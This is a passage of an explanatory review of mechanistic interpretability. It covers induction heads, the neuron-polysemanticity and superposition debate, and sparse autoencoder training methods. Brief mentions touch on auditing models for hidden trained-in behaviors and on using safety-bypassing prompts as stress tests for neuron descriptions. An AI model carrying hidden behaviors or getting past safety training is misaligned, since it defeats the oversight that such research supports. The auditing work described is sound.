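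Removing heads throughout the network did more harm. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of the heads in a BERT model trained for natural language inference, before performance dropped sharply. Heads that seem useless individually can matter together. If two heads move the same information, removing either one barely affects performance, but removing both may severely damage it.

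### Two heads that continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that work together in small Transformers without MLP blocks. They found induction heads, which complete patterns of the form A B … A by predicting B. One of their test passages, the opening of the first Harry Potter book, contains "Mrs Dursley". The tokenizer splits the surname, so the token "D" follows "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, an induction head predicts "D".

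The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At "D", a head in the first layer attends to the preceding token, "Mrs", and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in the second layer computes a query from it. This head's keys depend on what the first head wrote, so the key at "D" encodes "Mrs" and matches the query. The second head therefore attends to "D", copies its identity to the current position and raises the score of "D" as the next token.

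An attention map of the second head would show a thick line from the later "Mrs" to "D", which is where the information comes from. The head attends to "D" because the token before it is the earlier "Mrs". This is only apparent from the first head, so a reader who sees only the map might assume that something about "D" itself attracted the attention. A model with one layer cannot form this circuit, because it has no earlier head to write "Mrs" into the stream at "D".

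Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a sequence of random tokens, repeated in the same order. Statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also fit the account. In the induction heads, the matrices that match queries to keys strongly favored identical tokens, and those that determine the output mostly made an attended token more likely. This evidence comes close to supporting the strongest kind of claim, that we know the steps a model carries out, though only for very small models.

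### From small models to large ones

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in Transformers of any size. It defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

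They followed 34 models through training. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. A difference of 0.4 means that, on geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models also became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because they now assigned a higher probability to repeating "Dursley".

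Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The key at "D" can now encode "Mrs" without using an earlier head. As predicted, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

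The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment on their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
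| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also gave examples of induction heads in large models that do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the matching word in the other language during translation. Another helped to label pairs such as a month and an animal, giving about 65% of its attention to earlier pairs of the same type. Both also passed the test on repeated random tokens. But these examples were selected, and other kinds of heads that work in combination might form at the same point in training and account for much of the in-context learning in large models.

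Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior, so a head with that label may not be part of the circuit described above. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different circuit, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### What later studies found

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the term "in-context learning" in its more common sense, where a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one.

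They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, although function vector heads also tended to have high induction scores.

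Because of this correlation, removing induction heads can also remove function vector heads. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared those that were also function vector heads, the effect in models with over a billion parameters was about the same as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, but induction heads are not the main reason that larger models learn tasks from examples. They may help during training, since many function vector heads started out as induction heads and none changed in the other direction.

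*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related kind, symbolic induction heads, which help models learn abstract relations from examples. Their outputs also act as function vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that other researchers have found successor heads in several large models. These heads map a number or a day of the week to the next one.

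Such discoveries usually start from a behavior that someone has noticed. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead used the weights to score every possible connection in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. The score generalizes one that Elhage and colleagues had used for pairs of heads:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

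One component writes to the residual stream through the matrix $W$, a later one reads from it through the matrix $R$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $C$ is 0, the later component cannot read anything the earlier one writes. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not searched for them. In one model, a group of closely connected heads contained all five induction heads, and removing the group reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. In six models, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream, chosen using these scores, reduced induction by 82% to 96%.

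Wang's scores show which connections the weights allow, not which ones a model uses on a given text. The models in both ablation studies are also small by 2026 standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) aims for wider coverage by looking for a short program to describe each head, including those a model does not need for its predictions.

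Even a complete account of the heads would leave out most of the network, since Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP blocks contain about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. Many heads also use the output of MLP blocks, so researchers can understand less than the remaining third by studying attention alone.

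## Can a model be read one neuron at a time?

Neurons in the MLP blocks seem easier to study than attention heads at first, because each neuron produces a single number at each token. A researcher can run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages where this number is highest, and look for what they have in common. If the top passages for a neuron all had plural subjects, the researcher might label it a plural-subject neuron.

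Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how this method can mislead. They compared the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron across several collections of text. In one collection the sentences often seemed to share a single, simple concept, but in another the same neuron seemed to encode a different one. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English sentences, so it reveals only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, an encyclopedia contains few insults, so a researcher who used only encyclopedia text could miss that a neuron responds to them. The same illusion appeared for directions that combine many neurons.

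Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, described by Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In*, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes restricted to a few neurons at a time and found features spread over several polysemantic neurons, but also clean examples of neurons with a single meaning.

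### Why a network might mix unrelated things

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also look polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons might represent two features by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each feature affects both neurons, so both look polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular and the network has as many dimensions as features, so nothing is in superposition, and a change of axes would separate the features completely.

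*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from researchers at Anthropic, showed that superposition does occur in small artificial networks. The network receives a list of feature values $x$, compresses it into a shorter vector $h$, and tries to rebuild the original list:

$$h=Wx\qquad\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that the network gives to one feature, and $b$ is a learned list of biases. In the training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss

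$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, the network cannot keep all five apart. If the features are active most of the time, training gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. If they are rarely active, it spreads all five around a circle, in the shape of a pentagon.

We can check why this pays off. Let every feature be either 0 or 1 and equally important, and place five directions of length 1 at intervals of 72 degrees. When only the first feature is active, $h$ points in its direction, and the score for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and $h$. Going around the circle, the scores are

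$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The ReLU replaces the two negative scores with zero, so those features cause no error. The two neighbors each score $\cos 72^\circ=0.31$, so they would wrongly come out as partly active. A bias of −0.31 would bring them to 0 but would also lower the active feature to 0.69. Making all five directions about 20% longer corrects this by multiplying the scores by 1.45. With a bias of −0.45, the active feature is then exactly 1 and the other four are 0. Two dimensions can therefore store five features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

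Errors appear when two features are active together. If they are neighbors, the network detects both but gives each a value of 1.45. Otherwise, their directions partly cancel, and the network misses both and outputs 0.45 for the feature that lies between them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer, describes this kind of confusion with a network that is given "dog" and "heart" at once and might output "apple".

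Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, two given features are both active with probability $p^2$, which shrinks much faster than $p$. The table compares the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average value for each of the other three.

| How often each feature is active | Expected error, two features stored | Expected error, five features sharing |
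|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

At 1%, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 23, while at 50% it doubles the error. Most things a language model might represent are rare. Few passages mention cabinets, and even fewer mention the Gospel of John. The toy model therefore gives a good reason to expect superposition in language models.

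*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that the same might happen in practice, but doesn't prove that it does. The shared dimensions in the version above are more like the dimensions of the residual stream than neurons in the usual sense, because the network applies no nonlinear function to $h$. This difference became important in the later debate.

Many researchers nevertheless concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study, and from 2023 on they used sparse autoencoders to look for better ones.

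### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, withdrew its best-known evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early examples and that a network's own neurons are readable after all. Cammarata presents the essay, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, as informal and as a working hypothesis.

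Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which looked like strong evidence for superposition. Cammarata blames faults in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools for visualizing neurons. When the architecture was updated with newer improvements but the size and training data stayed the same, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation: it responds to a V shape that both share.

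Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The two explanations predict different results. If networks combine unrelated features in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mix features arbitrarily. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

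The evidence from image models is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compared its neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is another old architecture, but that reply would limit the claim of readability to some neural networks.

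For language models, the claim is about what Cammarata calls neuron poles. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the residual stream vector $x$:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate and is close to zero when $g\cdot x$ is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so the neuron's activation $a$ can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed output vector. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and the two signs, or poles, can have different meanings.

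In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

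Some of the difference comes from better tools. One automated tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had unrelated functions, because it examined only the words before the neuron fired and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Some of the difference also comes from what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalization and treats the later stages as extensions of the first.

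This account makes sense of many odd combinations after the fact, but an inventive person can find a link between almost any two things. It would be more convincing if a researcher could look at a neuron early in training and predict what else it will come to respond to. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

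### Testing the claim on a working model

On November 10, 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The team, which included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model splits each MLP block into many small blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

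They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. At every token, they kept the 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts that were most strongly activated and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Few neurons therefore matter much at any one token, but most may still be useful, because the neurons to keep were chosen separately for each token. The result also makes interpretation easier. Weak activations are usually the hardest to describe, and the result suggests that researchers can ignore most of them without losing much.

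Next they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Others had several groups. For example, one neuron's activations usually concern Colorado and occasionally tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

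Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model reads the description and judges whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| A model uses the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired |
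| A model writes new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is easier than it sounds. The description only has to help tell passages about Colorado from random text, so it could pass even if the neuron also responds to Utah. A judge that is 95% accurate can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every firing it correctly identifies.

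The simulation test is harder and more informative, because the predicted values have to work inside the model. The 73% figure shows that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do but miss a noticeable part. The third test provides good evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, though it would not reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Other groups have reached similar conclusions, which makes Goodfire's commercial interest less of a concern.

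Before Goodfire's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder latents. They built a procedure for tracing circuits directly through neurons, which avoids training a second network. On a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb form. This makes neurons a serious candidate for explaining how a model gets from "keys" to "are", though controlling the answer does not by itself show what each neuron contributes.

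### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons, including those that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, concern the inputs that activate them. But a neuron affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these output vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from a fellowship program at Anthropic. They read the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a direction inside the model into words.

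One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the name "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure should not be combined with Cammarata's 90%, which measures something different. Shone and Dunlap accept that one neuron can respond to very different inputs and ask only whether its contribution makes sense, so the John neuron passes their test. Someone who wants to know when the model will behave in a certain way still has to find every situation that activates the neuron.

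Shone and Dunlap tested two other reasons researchers had for giving up on neurons. The first was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so a description of a direction in layer 10 might not hold in layer 20. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

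This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. If the John neuron works with religion neurons for the Gospel and with software neurons for the password program, neither fact needs its own neuron. There are far more possible combinations than neurons, and each neuron still has a readable meaning.

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses for neurons. Neurons selected for their meaning detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model through further training.

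### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

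In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
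| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

To understand one prediction by the largest Gemma model completely, a reader would have to take in the contributions of 286,000 neurons, even if every neuron had a perfect label. The contrast with the hundred neurons that control subject-verb agreement is smaller than it looks, because the loss reflects everything that goes into predicting a token, including its topic, style and spelling, while the agreement test covers only whether the verb is singular or plural. A short list of neurons may therefore be enough for narrow questions, and the growing totals are a problem mainly for people who hope to understand everything a model does.

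The 7.8% also excludes the model's shared expert, which Goodfire left untouched and which is active on every token alongside the experts that the router selects. With the shared expert's neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The figure falls to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer. This is still sparser than any of the Gemma models.

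Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. This could be because a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. inneratom-ai tested this in two models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting of tokens rather than from the neurons. The study has not yet applied this check to the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

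All of this is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if every one of them were easy to describe. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

### How much would readable neurons explain?

Other researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture.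 Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

These comments date from October, before Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published their experiments. Those results somewhat weaken the criticism that the essay is only a hunch, but they don't weaken Hilton's objection. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a label for a neuron is only a small part of an explanation of what the model computes with it. We might know that one neuron responds to plural nouns and another makes "are" more likely, but not whether or when the first affects the second.

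To answer that, researchers need to read the connections between neurons, where superposition may return. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a typical well-trained Transformer without spare capacity has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream has more need for superposition because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. BERT-base, for example, has 48 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap.

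Linsefors gives several reasons to think that the neurons themselves are different. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference, and a network would probably gain too little from mechanisms that correct the errors. There is also some evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, while we would expect more under superposition. However, VPD would also give this result if it overlooked rare components.

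This position fits the toy model better than it may seem to. If the compressed vector represents the residual stream and the ReLU units represent the neurons that read from it, the toy model predicts that feature directions overlap in the stream but that each neuron responds mostly to one feature.

Interference in the stream can still spoil an explanation built from clean neurons. Suppose that a neuron reads one direction in a stream of 768 dimensions, that the outputs of unrelated neurons point in random directions, and that all vectors have length 1. An unrelated output then typically contributes about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, to what the neuron reads, compared with 1 from an output that matches exactly. If 1,000 unrelated neurons are active at once, their contributions typically add up to about $\sqrt{1000}\times0.036=1.1$, as much as the signal. Trained networks don't use random directions,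 and their directions are presumably arranged to reduce this noise, but the weights alone don't show which of these small connections matter.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behavior. Two components may be joined by a large weight even though they are never active on the same text, so someone reading the weights would see a connection that the model never uses. Earlier work at Anthropic had found many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike Cammarata, Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context. They would expect interference even with a perfect set of features, because every feature has to pass through the same narrow stream.

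### What would decide the matter

Some of the disagreement is about words, and a fixed definition would remove it. Researchers could decide in advance what counts as one job and set a minimum activation strength. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could then judge neurons from several models, mixed with random directions. If random directions seemed to have one main job almost as often as neurons do, the 90% would reflect how lenient the raters were. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in combinations of neurons, which is a good reason to include this control.

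The descriptions also need harder tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a theory is most valuable when it makes predictions about unfamiliar situations, so the value of a test depends on the texts that researchers use. The post suggests testing with patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt, strings of random words, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and prompts meant to bypass safety training. A description written from ordinary web text might fail on any of these, just as the labels for BERT's neurons failed on a new collection. The tests should also include near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron, to catch descriptions that are too broad.

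Tigges and colleagues report how well a description can substitute for a neuron's own activation. A more demanding experiment would replace the activations of every neuron in a layer, and then in the whole model, with values predicted from the descriptions. If the model kept working, the descriptions would contain most of the information it needs. If it failed even though each description worked well alone, the missing information would have to be in weak activations or in combinations of neurons, where someone reading one neuron at a time can't find it.

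Subject-verb agreement would be a manageable place to start, because its circuit has only about a hundred neurons. If researchers replace those neurons' activations with predicted values, the model should still prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still make its usual mistakes.

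## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and what has it found?

If a model stores its features in superposition, researchers have to work out the features' directions from its activations. They have mostly used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they train on activations saved from the model. The SAE converts each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then approximates the activation from the few nonzero ones. Each number is the output of one latent. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature, so the nonzero numbers show which features are active at a given token.

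### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation and $F$ the number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in $x$. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\qquad\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each latent has a vector $w_i$ that detects it, a number $b_i$ that sets how easily it activates, and a direction $d_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vector $c$ is the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over many activations:

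$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. It would be useless on its own, because an SAE with enough latents can copy its input perfectly along directions that mean nothing. The second term, called an L1 penalty, penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

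Recovering, say, 16,000 latent activations from 768 numbers is possible only if nearly all the activations are zero, and even then finding the exact solution is computationally very hard. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. Its encoder is about as powerful as a model's own MLP block, while a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot access.

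The loss uses neither labels nor the model's output. If changing a latent later has a sensible effect on what the model writes, this is independent evidence that the latent is meaningful, because the SAE was not trained on such effects.

### Why the penalty finds features, and when it merges them

Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations represents "red" by the direction (1,0) and "triangle" by (0,1). A text about something red produces the activation (1,0). An SAE with a latent for "red" can reconstruct this by setting that latent to 1, for a sparsity penalty of 1. An SAE whose latents point along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can reconstruct it just as well, but it has to set both latents to 0.71, which raises the penalty to 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the latents match the directions that the model uses.

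The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a red triangle, whose activation is (1,1). The latents for "red" and "triangle" rebuild it with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, a penalty of about 1.41. If red triangles are common and the SAE has an unused latent, it can lower its loss by using that latent for "red triangle". The latents for "red" and "triangle" then stay at zero on red triangles, although the model represents both properties.

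*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* raised this objection in early 2024, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examined it using a toy network much like the one above. Merging two properties is reasonable if they never occur apart, because nothing in the activations then distinguishes the pair from a single feature. But the SAE can also wrongly merge properties that vary independently and that the model treats separately.

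### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty has a second fault, which is easier to correct. It is meant to reduce the number of active latents, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. Suppose the right activation for a latent is 1, and its direction has length 1. The SAE then minimizes $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation, and the minimum is at $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

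In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. To check for shrinkage, they froze the choice of active latents and searched for values that lowered this error. The search tended to raise the activations of SAEs trained with L1, but not those of TopK SAEs. A drawback is that TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. A later version, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more latents than others.

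JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that $z$, the encoder's value before the activation function, is 1.0 when a feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.2 through as a false alarm. Lowering $b_i$ by 0.2 removes the false alarm but also reduces the true value to 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 sets the 0.2 to 0 and leaves the 1.0 unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had already separated deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is. JumpReLU does this with one extra number per latent, the threshold.

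Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) instead of on their sizes. This penalty is hard to train with because a tiny change in a latent's threshold usually changes nothing, which leaves no signal for adjusting it. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, so they estimated its slope from the readings close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, with the same number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Latents from all three were about equally easy to interpret.

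Neither TopK nor JumpReLU solves the red triangle problem. If the penalty is the number of active latents, using one merged latent reduces it from 2 to 1, which is a bigger reduction than under L1. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstruction, and one with too many finds other solutions that also mix them.

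Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction task instead. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first $m$ of them to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, for several values of $m$ at once:

$$L=\sum_{m\in M}\Big\lVert x-c-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2$$

They added a standard term that keeps latents in use, and used BatchTopK to limit the number of active ones. In our example, suppose the first group has only two latents. It has to rebuild red things, triangles and red triangles on its own, and it does this best with "red" and "triangle". A later latent for red triangles then has nothing left to rebuild.

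A Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. With an average of 40 active latents per token, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Its directions overlapped less, which suggests fewer merged features, and its specialized latents were much less likely to fire in place of the general ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that two training runs will produce the same latents.

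### Naming a latent and checking the name

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but unnamed. To name one, a researcher usually starts with the texts that activate it most strongly, as with neurons, and the same illusions can arise. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled texts evenly over the whole range of activation strengths. A rater then scored how well one explanation fitted the texts, without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The rater was one of the study's authors and scored only 162 latents and neurons.

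Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a procedure that OpenAI developed for neurons in 2023. One language model sees texts that activate the latent and writes a description. A model then uses only the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published the results for the first five latents in one of their SAEs, in arbitrary order:

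| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
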